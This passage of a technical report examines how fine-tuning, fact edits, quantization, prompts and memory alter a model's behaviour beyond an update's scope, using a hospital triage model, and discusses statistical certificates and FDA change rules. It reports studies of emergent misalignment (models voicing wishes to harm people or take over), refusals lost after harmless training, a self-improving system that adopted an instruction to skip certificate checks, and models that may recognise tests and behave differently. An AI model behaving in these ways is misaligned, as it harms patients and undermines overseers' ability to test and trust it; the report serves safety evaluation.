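Training a model to change specific facts can also change its answers to questions outside the update's scope. Usama and Qadir trained Qwen on 400 deliberately false facts, so every target was an answer the model would previously have rejected. The model learned to avoid whichever answer it would otherwise have chosen. It changed 98 percent of its answers to out-of-scope questions, and its accuracy on them fell to 7.6 percent, below the 28.6 percent expected from guessing. Two methods that directly alter selected layers of the network changed 2.4 to 3.6 percent of out-of-scope answers on Qwen, but 7.7 to 18.2 percent on Llama.

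*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that an edit was more likely to change the answer to an unrelated question if the question shared wording with the edit. An average can hide this kind of damage. One version of the false-facts update, trained to limit its side effects, had an overall leakage rate of 5.3 percent on Qwen, yet it changed around nine in ten answers about facts neighbouring the edited ones.

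Standard tests may also miss side effects because they measure the wrong thing. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026), a benchmark of yes-or-no questions showed almost no shift after a set of edits. But in longer answers, the edited model digressed into the politics of Belarus and Albania and was more willing to justify harm or deception.

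### Lost refusals after harmless training

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but later training can weaken this behaviour even when the new data contain nothing harmful. Qi and colleagues reported this effect in 2023 with ordinary instruction-following data, and *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists four later studies that also found it. Some harmless examples weaken safety more than others. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites a 2024 study by He and colleagues as showing that harmless examples degrade safety when a model represents them similarly to harmful ones.

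The size of the loss varies widely. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, cite a 2025 study in which harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51 percent in models that use all their weights for every word. Usama and Qadir found a much smaller effect. They tested models with the medical update on 720 unsafe prompts, and the update changed whether the models refused on 1.4 to 2.1 percent of them, or about 10 to 15 prompts. Some changes were towards refusal and others away from it. Rerunning the models without the update changed 0.3 to 1.0 percent of the decisions. The update trained the models only to choose an answer letter, which may explain the small effect. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) reports failures across 16 open and closed models, but with a technique designed to remove refusals, so it is weak evidence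 about accidental losses.

*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) argues that fine-tuning can weaken refusals because models learn to refuse in a formulaic way. Training links many different harmful requests to the same few stock phrases, a pattern that models learn easily but that is also easily disrupted. The paper also notes that mixing safety examples into the new training data does not reliably preserve refusals, so an operator who adds such examples still has to test the result.

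Losing refusals matters little for the hospital's sorting model, which can only output one of four classes. But an agent that writes to patients might explain how to take a dangerous dose after an update that looked harmless.

### Broad misalignment from narrow training

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, then asked it about unrelated subjects. Some of its answers expressed a willingness to harm people or a wish to take over the world, although the training data contained no such statements. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. The headline rate of misaligned answers, about 20 percent, came from eight questions they had selected afterwards for interesting behaviour. The rate was 6 percent on the 48 questions they had registered in advance.

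Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and on 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. They trained one version of each open model on insecure code and another on secure code, then had both versions complete 240 unfinished sentences about subjects such as deception, power and violence. Another model scored the completions from 0 to 10. Comparing the two versions separates the effect of insecure code from the effects of fine-tuning on code in general.

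GPT-4o again became misaligned, with misaligned answers rising by 13.4 percentage points on these sentences and 23.1 points on a test of deception. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both above 200 billion parameters, showed a significant effect in both training runs. Three others showed it in only one run. A single training run with no significant effect is therefore weak evidence that an update is safe.

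Whether fine-tuning causes misalignment depends on the training data as well as the model. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which training Qwen3-32B on insecure code produced no misalignment, while training it on medical data produced misalignment in about 42 percent of answers. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes that other researchers have induced the effect with financial and sports data, and with small add-on weights.

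Misalignment usually appeared late in training. In five of the seven runs where it occurred, stopping early avoided a statistically significant effect and kept at least 90 percent of the coding skill. Developers who save checkpoints can therefore use an earlier one, but it may still be misaligned. An effect too small to reach statistical significance may still be real, and the early checkpoint of Qwen3-235B was about as misaligned as the fully trained version under adversarial prompts.

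Other replications have had mixed results. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it sensitive to minor features of the data. Differences in response length explained most of the almost immediate recovery that a misaligned model seemed to make after a few good examples. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage was broad but uneven across questions, and that the model's internal state before fine-tuning partly predicted which questions would be affected. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause as contested. Some researchers think training strengthens a harmful persona already present in the model, while others point to the intent implied by the data or to the training process.

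Attempts to prevent the effect can also hide it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study in which three countermeasures used in production reduced misalignment, but some remained and appeared only in response to certain triggers, including harmless prompts. Tests should therefore include prompts that resemble the training data as well as neutral ones.

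Emergent misalignment is therefore a real risk when some large models are fine-tuned on some kinds of data, but most fine-tunes are unlikely to cause it. The newest models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested date from 2025, so leading models in late 2026 could be more or less susceptible.

### Level accuracy, different answers

Reducing a model's numerical precision involves no training, but the rounding still changes some of its answers. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, measured this on two models from Cloudflare, with 9 and 27 billion parameters. Like the hospital's model, these models choose one option from a fixed set.

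On 31,275 public questions, a 4-bit version of the larger model got six fewer right than the 16-bit original. It got 436 questions wrong that the original had answered correctly, and 430 right that the original had missed. Including changes from one wrong answer to another, 3.2 percent of answers changed. At that rate, 320 of the hospital's messages would change class each week while its accuracy score stayed level.

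Blagojevich and Sunderland also measured how many flips were unrelated to precision. On a subset of 2,400 questions, restarting the server, changing the serving software or regrouping the requests altered between 0 and 0.92 percent of decisions. Reducing the weights to 8 bits changed 0.9 to 2.1 percent, and reducing them to 4 bits changed 3.5 to 5.8 percent. They had wrongly predicted that one of the 8-bit formats would be indistinguishable from a restart.

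Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, found the same thing in reward models, which score answers so that a system can choose the better one. Across eight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, reducing the weights to 4 bits changed 1.1 to 12.3 percent of the choices between two answers. In the most striking case, 60 choices went from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by 0.03 percentage points.

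They describe rounding as random noise added to the margin, the difference between the two answers' scores. If $m$ is the original margin and $\sigma$ the typical size of the noise, the chance of a flip is roughly

$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A choice whose margin equals the noise flips about 16 percent of the time, and one with twice that margin about 2 percent. The formula overestimated the total number of flips in all 30 settings of the main group of reward models. For one language model acting as a judge, it predicted 23.6 percent when the true figure was 37.6 percent. Smaller models flipped more, because more of their choices were close.

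A flip is not necessarily harmful, since the incumbent may have been guessing. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) tested whether two small models changed their answers when the options appeared in a different order. The 4-bit versions did so more often, but no more than their lower accuracy would predict. Close calls still deserve the hospital's attention, because a mistake on a message that falls between emergency and same day can delay a patient's care by hours.

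Serving software can change outputs too. *Exact on Paper* (2026) cites a study of speculative decoding, a shortcut in which a fast method drafts several words for the model to check. In one popular program, text produced this way exactly matched the ordinary output on 65.6 to 96.9 percent of prompts. Counting every mismatch overstates the problem, because different wording can carry the same answer.

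### Prompts, tools and stored memory

Changing a prompt can alter a model's behaviour without changing its weights, and an instruction's importance to its author is a poor guide to its effect. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) examined 17 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Instructions about persona or format deeply changed the models' internal processing, while safety instructions barely changed it, and deeper changes came with larger effects on behaviour. If this holds for the hospital's model, asking for a new answer layout could affect the sorting more than adding a warning about chest pain.

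Memory can change a system's behaviour between reviews without an engineer proposing an update. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) ran agents with and without memory on identical streams of ordinary emails, and the agents with memory committed more safety violations. According to the paper, the topics of the emails also shifted over time, so the totals do not show how much risk came from accumulated memory. In *RedDebate* (2025), by contrast, memories of safety feedback did not substantially lower accuracy or cause many refusals, so what a system stores probably matters more than whether it has memory.

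An instruction that a system stores while doing one task can affect its later work on unrelated tasks. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a system that rewrites its own instructions. Some test tasks used untrusted security certificates, so the system added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean ones. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends separate controls over what a system writes to memory, how long it keeps each entry, and how it retrieves and deletes entries.

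None of these studies isolates how adding a single tool or document affects a model's unrelated behaviour, so reviewers of those changes have to rely on analysing what the system's permissions allow.

### Side effects by type of update

| Update | Side effects observed | Strength of the evidence | Checks this suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune on one subject | About 7 to 17% of out-of-scope decisions change; accuracy stays nearly level | Good for multiple-choice answers, from one preprint; weaker for free text | Compare decisions outside the scope, separately for each class |
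| Fine-tune on a new rule | About 7 to 33% of out-of-scope decisions change, depending on the model; the model may learn the layout instead of the rule | Several models, but a single task | Shuffle the options in training; test unrelated inputs |
| Harmless fine-tune of a chat model or agent | Weaker refusals | Many studies agree that it can happen; the size varies widely | Repeat the refusal tests after every update |
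| Fine-tune on flawed or harmful examples | Misalignment on unrelated subjects | Replicated in GPT-4o and two very large open models; inconsistent elsewhere | Ask open-ended questions; repeat the training run; test early checkpoints |
| Reinforcement learning | Small effects on multiple-choice answers can hide large ones in free text | Few runs | Test in the format the system will use |
| Edit to a fact | 2 to 18% of out-of-scope decisions change with specialised methods; far more after training on false facts alone | Moderate | Test neighbouring facts, similar wording and long answers |
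| Reduced precision | 1 to 2% of decisions flip at 8 bits and 1 to 12% at 4 bits | Strong; separate studies agree | Count flips in each direction, especially among close calls |
| New serving software | Under 1% of decisions flip | Two models in one study | Rerun stored messages at realistic load |
| New system prompt | Format and persona instructions have the largest effects | Mostly measurements inside the models | Rerun all stored messages, even after a change of layout |
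| Stored memory or instructions | More violations; bad instructions pass to later versions | Early and mixed | Test with a full memory; record where each entry came from |
| New tool or document | Not isolated in these studies | Weak | Examine combinations of permissions |
| New checkpoint from a provider | May combine several of these effects | Large rounds of training remain unmeasured here | Full review |

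### Whether a small change is a safe one

Among updates of the same kind, smaller ones usually do less damage. When Usama and Qadir reduced the add-on weights to a quarter of their strength, leakage in the medical and policy updates fell to between 4.4 and 7.5 percent. That was still several times the variation of an unchanged model, and the policy update lost about half its intended effect.

Across different kinds of update, size is a poor guide to how much behaviour changes beyond the update's purpose. In Qwen, small LoRA add-ons changed more out-of-scope decisions than training every weight in small steps did: 9.9 against 6.1 percent for the medical update, and 21.8 against 15.4 percent for the policy update. Updates that use little data or computing can also have large effects. Training on 400 false facts was enough to change nearly all of Qwen's decisions. Retraining all the weights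 took less than three minutes on one chip, and with larger steps it changed 71 percent of Llama's out-of-scope decisions. Reducing precision changes answers without any training. A screen that approves an update because it used little computing, including a screen based on a legal threshold, would miss all of these cases.

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) shows how a small change in weights could count as evidence of safety. The method calculates a region around the current weights in which the model provably keeps a specified property, such as a minimum accuracy on an earlier task. Any update that stays inside the region passes, whatever data produced it. However, the guarantee covers only the specified property, so a region certified for average accuracy could still contain weights that would make the model send a particular kind of emergency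 to the routine queue. The published tests used tasks such as image recognition and hate speech detection.

A small change in weights, data or training compute therefore does not reliably indicate a small change in behaviour. On the hospital's form, the size of an update can be a reason for more review, but never for less. An engineer who wants to skip the full review has to test the candidate on messages outside its declared scope and show that few answers changed and that none of the changes moved an emergency to a lower class.

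## Comparing the candidate with the model it replaces

The hospital compares the candidate with the current model in a series of tests, starting with the one that takes the fewest resources. If the candidate fails a test, the hospital sends it back to the engineers without using up the data for the next one.

### The order of the tests

The series starts with a regression set, a fixed collection of stored messages with agreed answers. It holds the messages from the last full review and every message that has caused an incident. If an earlier version put "my chest feels tight since the new tablets" in the routine queue, that message stays in the set permanently. The hospital scores the incident messages one by one, because a candidate that repeats a mistake that harmed a patient should fail however well it does on the rest.

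A fixed test set cannot reflect current traffic, and it becomes less informative with repeated use (Balachandran, 2026, *Pay Only for Disagreement*). Engineers who see the scores adjust the next candidate to raise them, and if they try enough candidates, one will pass by luck. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated a search through 100 candidates that were all slightly too harmful to release. When any candidate that passed a test with a 5 percent error rate could go live, at least one got through in 97.5 percent of trials. Dividing the 5 percent error rate among the 100 candidates cut this to 3.0 percent. The simulated candidates failed independently of one another, but successive versions of a real model would share many mistakes, so a harmful one would probably pass by luck less often.

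The hospital therefore also needs recent messages that nurses have labelled and that nobody has used to train a candidate or choose between candidates. Each batch gives an uncontaminated result only once. Afterwards the hospital can add it to the regression set and test the next candidate on a new batch.

Safety tests come next. For the sorting model, these include messages that try to give it orders, such as "mark this as an emergency", as well as blank messages and messages in two languages. An agent needs the refusal tests again, along with new attempts to break its restrictions. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends measuring how an agent reaches a result as well as the result itself, for example by counting how often it violates a constraint. An agent might write a harmless reply after opening the wrong patient's record, and a test of the reply alone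 would miss the error.

The last test before release is a shadow run. The candidate receives a copy of every live message while the current model continues to handle them, and the hospital stores the candidate's answers without acting on them. A week covers 10,000 messages, including kinds nobody thought to include in a test set. The main cost is running two models at once.

Shadow runs work less well for agents, because the two versions can be compared only until their actions differ. If the candidate would have asked a patient a different question, for example, the hospital never sees the patient's answer, because the patient is replying to the incumbent.

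### Why average accuracy misleads

The 1.1-point gain in accuracy outside the scope of Usama and Qadir's medical fine-tune of Qwen hid changes in both directions, since 7.7 percent of those decisions switched between right and wrong. If $x$ is the percentage that became right and $y$ the percentage that became wrong, then

$$x + y = 7.7, \qquad x - y = 1.1$$

so 4.4 percent became right and 3.3 percent became wrong. Another 2.2 percent moved from one wrong answer to another. If the hospital's medicines update did the same to the 8,160 weekly messages outside its scope, 359 would newly go to the right class and 269 to the wrong one. The accuracy score would show only a gain of 90.

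A negative flip is an input that the incumbent model handled correctly and the candidate gets wrong. Negative flips can do more harm than the same number of old mistakes, because staff adapt to the mistakes they know about. If a nurse knows that the model missorts messages about insulin, she checks those herself, but she has no reason to check the kinds of messages it has always sorted correctly.

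Usama and Qadir credit Bansal and colleagues with observing in 2019 that an update can break behaviour users rely on even when average accuracy improves. In 2021 Yan and colleagues proposed a way to train new models to produce fewer negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Echterhoff and colleagues extended the work to language models in 2024, documenting such regressions when developers update a base model and the add-on weights trained for it.

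Current models still show the effect. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge whether a document answers a search query. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with the correct judgments more often than version 3.1 did, yet it misjudged 5.7 percent of the cases that version 3.1 had judged correctly. Moving from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash produced such negative flips in 4.8 percent of cases with one prompt and 11.5 percent with another. Going back to an older version could cause more flips than the upgrade had, so a rollback may also disrupt work that has adapted to the newer model.

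Predicting which answers will flip would save testers much effort. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested signals available when a model answers and found none that worked universally. The incumbent's uncertainty helped predict which decisions the medical and legal fine-tunes would change, but those changes can include improvements. The hospital therefore has to compare the two models' answers to find the negative flips.

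Negative flip rates from different papers are not always comparable, because papers divide by different totals. If the incumbent sorts 940 of 1,000 messages correctly and the candidate gets 30 of those 940 wrong, the rate is 3.0 percent of all messages but 3.2 percent of those the incumbent got right. *No Universal Signal* divides by the number the incumbent got right.

A single flip rate also counts all mistakes equally. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, argue that averaging minor and serious errors together hides the difference between them. They set firm limits on severe harms, so that gains elsewhere cannot make up for them. The hospital can do the same by counting each of the 12 kinds of misclassification separately and setting its strictest limit on emergencies that move to a lower class.

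### A certificate for a declared scope

Counting negative flips takes labels, because somebody has to decide which answer was right. Usama and Qadir's certificate, which puts an upper bound on an update's leakage, needs none. The procedure has four steps:

1. Before training, write a rule that determines whether an input is in scope, and publish a checksum of the rule.
2. Measure the noise floor, which is how often the unchanged incumbent disagrees with itself when run again under different serving conditions.
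3. Run both models on inputs outside the scope that played no part in training or choosing the candidate, and count the decisions that differ.
4. After each input, calculate an upper bound on the leakage, and stop when the bound reaches the tolerance.

The checksum prevents the developer from changing the scope after training. Without it, the developer could define the scope as the inputs that changed, and the leakage would be zero. A developer could still declare every input in scope from the start, so the certificate has to state how much of the traffic the scope covers.

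Let $t$ be the number of inputs examined so far, $S$ the number of changed decisions and $\alpha$ the accepted chance of issuing a false certificate. The data rule out a leakage rate $p$ once

$$M_t(p) = \frac{S!\,(t-S)!}{(t+1)!\;p^{S}(1-p)^{t-S}} \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

The upper bound is the highest leakage rate that the data have not ruled out. $M_t(p)$ is like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against the claim that the leakage rate is $p$. If the claim is true, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the game lasts. With $\alpha$ at 5 percent, the operator can check $M_t(p)$ after every input and still have at most a 5 percent chance of issuing a false certificate.

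Suppose the tolerance is 5 percent and no decision changes. Then $S$ is zero, and the condition becomes

$$(t+1) \times 0.95^{t} \le 0.05$$

which first holds at 158 inputs. An operator who fixes the sample size in advance needs only

$$0.95^{n} \le 0.05$$

which first holds at 59.

The smaller number is valid only if the operator treats a single changed decision as a failure. Watching the count does no harm unless the operator sees a change and decides to continue. A fixed-size test can allow one change in 93 inputs, or two in 124, but an operator who moves on to the next size after each failure gets several chances to pass. If the true leakage is exactly 5 percent, the chance of passing at one of those three sizes is about 9 percent, not 5. More frequent checks raise that chance further. In a simulation with a 2 percent tolerance, Usama and Qadir recalculated an ordinary bound after every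 five inputs and wrongly certified 33 percent of updates whose leakage was exactly at the tolerance.

The larger number of inputs lets the operator continue after a change. One change raises the requirement from 158 inputs to 210. The operator can also see the data before deciding which tolerance to certify, and this accounts for many of the extra inputs. Usama and Qadir give another test for a tolerance fixed in advance. It also lets the operator check the results after every input, and it needs at most 72 inputs if nothing changes.

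A sample with no changes is a best case, because even an unchanged model's decisions can vary. Regrouping the requests changed 0.7 percent of the unchanged Qwen model's decisions, and at that rate a sample of 158 inputs would contain at least one change about two times in three. Across six models this noise floor ranged from 0.4 to 1.2 percent, so certifying leakage much below 1 percent is not possible. Nearly all of the noise came from close decisions. When Usama and Qadir counted only decisions where the incumbent had a clear preference, the floor fell to 0.04 percent for Qwen and 0.01 percent for Llama. The hospital could also count clear decisions separately if its provider returns probabilities.

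### Certificates over several updates

An operator who certifies each update against the previous version can add up the bounds to limit total drift from the original model. If the original and latest models disagree on a message that was outside every declared scope, at least one update must have changed the decision. The total drift on such messages is therefore no greater than the sum of the leakage from each update. Four updates certified at 5 percent allow up to 20 percent drift, and after 20 updates the bound reaches 100 percent and no longer limits drift.

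The chances of a false certificate also add up. To keep the total at 5 percent over any number of updates, Usama and Qadir give update number $k$ an error allowance of

$$\alpha_k = \frac{6 \times 0.05}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

This is 3.0 percent for the first update and 0.19 percent for the fourth. If no decisions change, the first update needs 169 inputs and the fourth needs 229, a modest increase. Each update should also have fresh inputs, because once a set has been used to choose which model goes live, it is no longer an independent test of the next model.

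Usama and Qadir applied four fine-tunes in sequence, each trained to limit its leakage. The final Qwen model differed from the original on 4.3 percent of messages outside all four scopes. Adding the four certificates gave a bound of 12.0 percent, while comparing the final model directly with the original gave one of 5.2 percent. The tighter bound is another reason to compare candidates directly with the reference version, and to add certificates together only when the hospital can no longer run that version.

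### Rival statistical methods

Balachandran's method, DISCERN, tests whether the candidate makes more mistakes than the incumbent. The candidate's error rate can exceed the incumbent's by at most the share of messages on which they disagree. If the tolerance is 1 percentage point and they disagree on less than 1 percent of messages, the candidate meets the tolerance without any labeling. If they disagree more often, reviewers label a random sample of the disagreements.

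This makes the hospital's earlier problem more manageable. Estimating the candidate's rate of misplaced emergencies to within 0.3 percentage points takes about 8,400 confirmed emergencies. If the two models disagree on 1 percent of messages, estimating the difference between their rates with the same precision takes about 4,300. Collecting that many would still take nearly nine weeks, but nurses would have to read only the messages on which the models disagree, about 860 of the 86,000 received in that time.

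Balachandran tested the method on 785 pairs of models with a tolerance of 1 percentage point. It cleared 56 percent of the harmless updates without any labels. Those with more disagreement needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when reviewers labelled messages at random. The method also caught 98.6 percent of updates that lowered accuracy by at least 2 points, and raised no false alarms. The tests included two ways of making a model cheaper to run. Reducing numerical precision did almost no harm, but a cruder compression of the weights lowered accuracy by a median of 14 points, which an engineer might not expect from an efficiency change.

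Most of these pairs differed only in a small classifier on top of a fixed network, and the two models in a harmless pair typically disagreed on less than 0.1 percent of inputs. Updates to language models change far more. In Usama and Qadir's medical fine-tune of Qwen, the in-scope changes alone affected 4.1 percent of all decisions, so the update could not have qualified for the label-free result at 1 percent even if no changes had leaked outside the scope. Balachandran tested the method on 70 pairs of language models, none with more than 1.4 billion parameters, and it caught about 92 percent of the larger losses.

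The guarantee also depends on how reviewers choose what to label. They can favour disagreements that look suspicious if the method corrects for this, but their choice cannot depend on the outcome. If nurses label a message because a patient complained about it, the estimate becomes biased.

An overall result can hide harm to a particular group. Zhang and colleagues divide the test data into slices, such as emergencies, messages in Spanish and messages to the children's clinic, and have the operator keep the current model if the candidate fails on any slice.

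A team that releases a candidate because its tests found no significant harm may miss real harms, since few harms are statistically significant in noisy data. It is safer to require evidence that any loss is smaller than the tolerance. Zhang and colleagues compared the two rules in a simulation with 32 slices of 512 examples, in which the candidate was slightly too harmful on one slice. The candidate passed in 99.7 percent of trials under the "no detected harm" rule and in 2.6 percent under the stricter rule. Adding slices made the "no detected harm" rule worse, because the usual correction for running many tests makes each harm harder to detect.

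The stricter rule requires more test data. In a trial on handwritten digits, further training raised average accuracy from 94.8 to 95.9 percent, but the procedure kept the incumbent in all five runs. It had only 35 to 37 test examples per digit. With so few examples, the formula that Zhang and colleagues used would require a candidate to beat the incumbent by about 38 points on every digit, at a 5 percent error rate and their tolerance of 3 points. A candidate that only matched the incumbent would need more than 6,600 examples per digit to pass. Formulas that account for how rarely the models disagree would require fewer.

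Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certify their region of weights before the candidate exists. If training produces weights outside the region, they move those weights to a point inside it. The calculation has to bound the output for every set of weights in the region at once, and the bounds become looser as a network gets deeper and wider. In a deep network, the early layers may have almost no room to change. The method also requires access to the weights, which a customer of a closed model does not have.

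| Method | What it can show | Labels | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared-scope certificate (Usama and Qadir) | Few decisions changed outside the scope | None | Cannot tell good changes from bad ones |
| DISCERN (Balachandran) | Overall accuracy fell by less than the tolerance | Some disagreements, or none | Gains can hide losses |
| Slice-by-slice test (Zhang and colleagues) | No chosen group lost more than its tolerance | All test examples | Needs a lot of data for each group; flips can cancel out within a group |
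| Certified region of weights (Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues) | Every update within the region keeps the property | Examples used to calculate the region | Loose bounds for large networks |

For its own fine-tunes, the hospital would do best to combine the declared-scope certificate with nurses' labels on the disagreements and set a separate limit for emergencies. A new checkpoint from the provider has no declared scope, because a release note is not a rule for sorting inputs. The certificate therefore does not apply, and the hospital has to rely on labelled disagreements and slices.

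### Training the candidate to match the incumbent

None of Usama and Qadir's ordinary LoRA fine-tunes on medicine, law or the new filing policy met even a 5 percent tolerance. They then added a second goal to the training, which they call anchoring. The candidate learns the new task and, on a separate set of prompts without labels, learns to give the same probabilities as the incumbent. Training minimises

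$$\text{task loss} + \beta \times \text{average } \text{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_1)$$

where the average divergence is over the extra prompts and $\beta$ determines how much matching the incumbent matters.

| Update | Qwen, ordinary | Qwen, anchored | Llama, ordinary | Llama, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 9.9% | 1.4% | 15.9% | 2.5% |
| Policy | 21.8% | 1.1% | 30.5% | 2.0% |

These leakage rates are for a $\beta$ of 10. Removing the mistaken rule about option letters accounted for part of the policy update's improvement. But even when the researchers shuffled the options, anchoring with a $\beta$ of 1 reduced leakage to about a quarter. All six anchored medical, legal and policy candidates received a 5 percent certificate after 200 to 1,750 unlabelled inputs.

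With anchoring, the policy update kept its intended effect, but the small medical gain on Qwen shrank from 2.8 percentage points to between 1.5 and 2.2. Anchoring also removes useful side effects, such as the 1.1-point improvement outside medicine. In a later check on held-out questions, 12 of 13 anchored candidates trained by other methods or at other sizes earned the certificate. For three of those 12, the researchers could not confirm that the update still had its intended effect. An update that does nothing would pass most easily, so a certificate should always be reported with a measurement of what the update achieved.

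Anchoring works only if the extra prompts resemble the traffic the operator wants to protect. Matching the incumbent on general chat text left leakage between 8.4 and 30.0 percent. For the small model trained on mathematics, anchoring on multiple-choice questions reduced the share of changed factual answers only from 36.3 to 29.4 percent. Adding factual questions in the same free-text format reduced it to 12.3 percent. The method also failed when training steps were large, and no version of a third model, Mistral-7B, reliably met the requirement for the 5 percent certificate.

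The hospital may be unable to use anchoring if its provider's fine-tuning service does not let customers change the training goal. It could instead mix the incumbent's own answers into the training data, but in the study, that approach and a penalty on weight changes each left at least 6.5 percent leakage. The hospital could also keep both models and send the new one only messages within the declared scope. This prevents any leakage outside the scope as the sorting rule defines it. But when Usama and Qadir used a language model to sort messages, it recognised only 63 to 77 percent of those that belonged in the scope, and the update lost 10 to 25 percent of its intended effect.

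### Limits of testing before release

Rare failures are the hardest to rule out. To show with 95 percent confidence that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 emergencies, the hospital needs

$$\frac{\ln 20}{-\ln(1 - 0.0001)} \approx 30{,}000$$

emergencies without a single failure. At 500 a week, that takes 60 weeks, which is longer than many models stay in service. Engineers can write extra test messages about rare conditions, and they should, but passing those shows that the model handles the cases they thought of. It does not establish how often the model fails on real ones.

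Free text is difficult for a different reason, which is that trivial changes often alter what a reply says. In open-ended chat, regrouping requests alone altered the substance of 11 to 21 percent of replies, and tiny random changes to the weights altered 23 to 28 percent. Under those conditions, no update could qualify for a certificate at 5 or even 10 percent. For an agent that writes to patients, the hospital could reduce each reply to a few decisions, such as whether it tells the patient to call an ambulance, and compare those. Usama and Qadir suggest such summaries but did not test them.

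A candidate that agrees with the incumbent also repeats its mistakes. If the incumbent wrongly sends messages about a certain drug reaction to the routine queue, a candidate that does the same has no leakage and no negative flips on those messages. Labelling only the messages on which the models disagree would not reveal the error either. Nurses therefore have to label a random sample of the messages on which the models agree, to check whether the shared answers are right.

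Later traffic may also differ from the test traffic. For example, a shadow run in June contains few messages about influenza. Usama and Qadir show that if no kind of message outside the scope becomes more than three times as common, the share of all traffic with leaked changes can at most triple, for example from 2 to 6 percent. This limit helps with seasonal shifts in familiar messages, but not with kinds of message absent from the test, such as questions about a drug that had not yet reached the market.

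All of these methods also rely on the model behaving the same way in the test as in use. If a model can recognise a test and responds differently to it, a larger sample will only measure its test behaviour more precisely. A regression set of tidy, familiar messages would be easier to recognise as a test than a shadow run, where the candidate receives the same live text as the incumbent. Even in a shadow run, an agent might notice that its bookings never appear in the calendar. The hospital can make tests harder to recognise by keeping the prompt and format identical to live use and having simulated tools return realistic results, but it cannot be sure that no difference remains.

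## Approving future changes in advance: the FDA's predetermined change control plans

A candidate that passes its tests still needs approval before it goes live. For a medical device in the United States, the maker may have to get that approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and a maker that retrains a model every few months could need it several times a year. Since December 2022, makers have also been able to describe future changes when they apply to sell the device, and the FDA can authorise those changes in advance.

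### When a software change needs a new submission

Most AI devices reach the US market through a premarket notification, or 510(k), in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. IntuitionLabs, a company that sells AI training to drug makers, found 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI devices on 5 September 2026, and 96.2 percent of them had a 510(k) number.

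A federal regulation, 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), requires a new 510(k) for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or that alters its intended use in a major way. In *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), the FDA breaks the rule down into questions:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect?
2. Does it only return the device to the specification of the version the FDA last cleared?
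3. Does it create or alter a risk of significant harm that the cleared device does not already control effectively?
4. Does it require a new or altered safeguard against such harm?
5. Could it significantly affect the device's clinical functions or performance?

If the answer to question 1 or 2 is yes, the maker usually only has to document the change. If the answer to any of the other questions is yes, the maker probably has to submit a new 510(k). Significant harm includes any injury that needs professional medical treatment.

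The FDA counts a new cause of a known hazard as a new risk. In one of its examples, a maker adds a newly calculated measure to a brain activity monitor. The old monitor could already mislead a doctor with a wrong number, but an error in the new calculation is a new cause that the existing safeguards do not cover, so the maker has to file. A reactor company in the same position could often go ahead without approval, because the test in section 50.59 depends on the result of a malfunction rather than its cause.

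The FDA also accepts that traditional statistics cannot give the probability of a software failure. If a maker cannot estimate how likely harm is, it should judge the risk by severity alone. A mistake by the hospital's model could delay treatment for a heart attack, so almost any retraining would count as a serious risk unless an existing safeguard would catch the mistake in time.

A maker has to file a new 510(k) if its assessment finds that a change could have a significant effect, even when every test goes well. This includes improvements, so a maker that retrains a model to make it much more accurate will probably have to file for that reason alone. Makers also have to compare each changed device with the version the FDA last cleared, as the hospital does with its reference version.

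As of June 2026, the FDA still listed this guidance as final. The agency has also added a note to the companion guidance on other kinds of change, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017). The note refers device makers to the quality management rules in effect since February 2026.

### The three parts of a plan

According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA introduced the idea of a predetermined change control plan in 2019, and Congress authorised such plans in 2022. A maker does not need a new submission for a change consistent with its authorised plan. The EU AI Act has a similar exemption for changes a provider specifies in advance.

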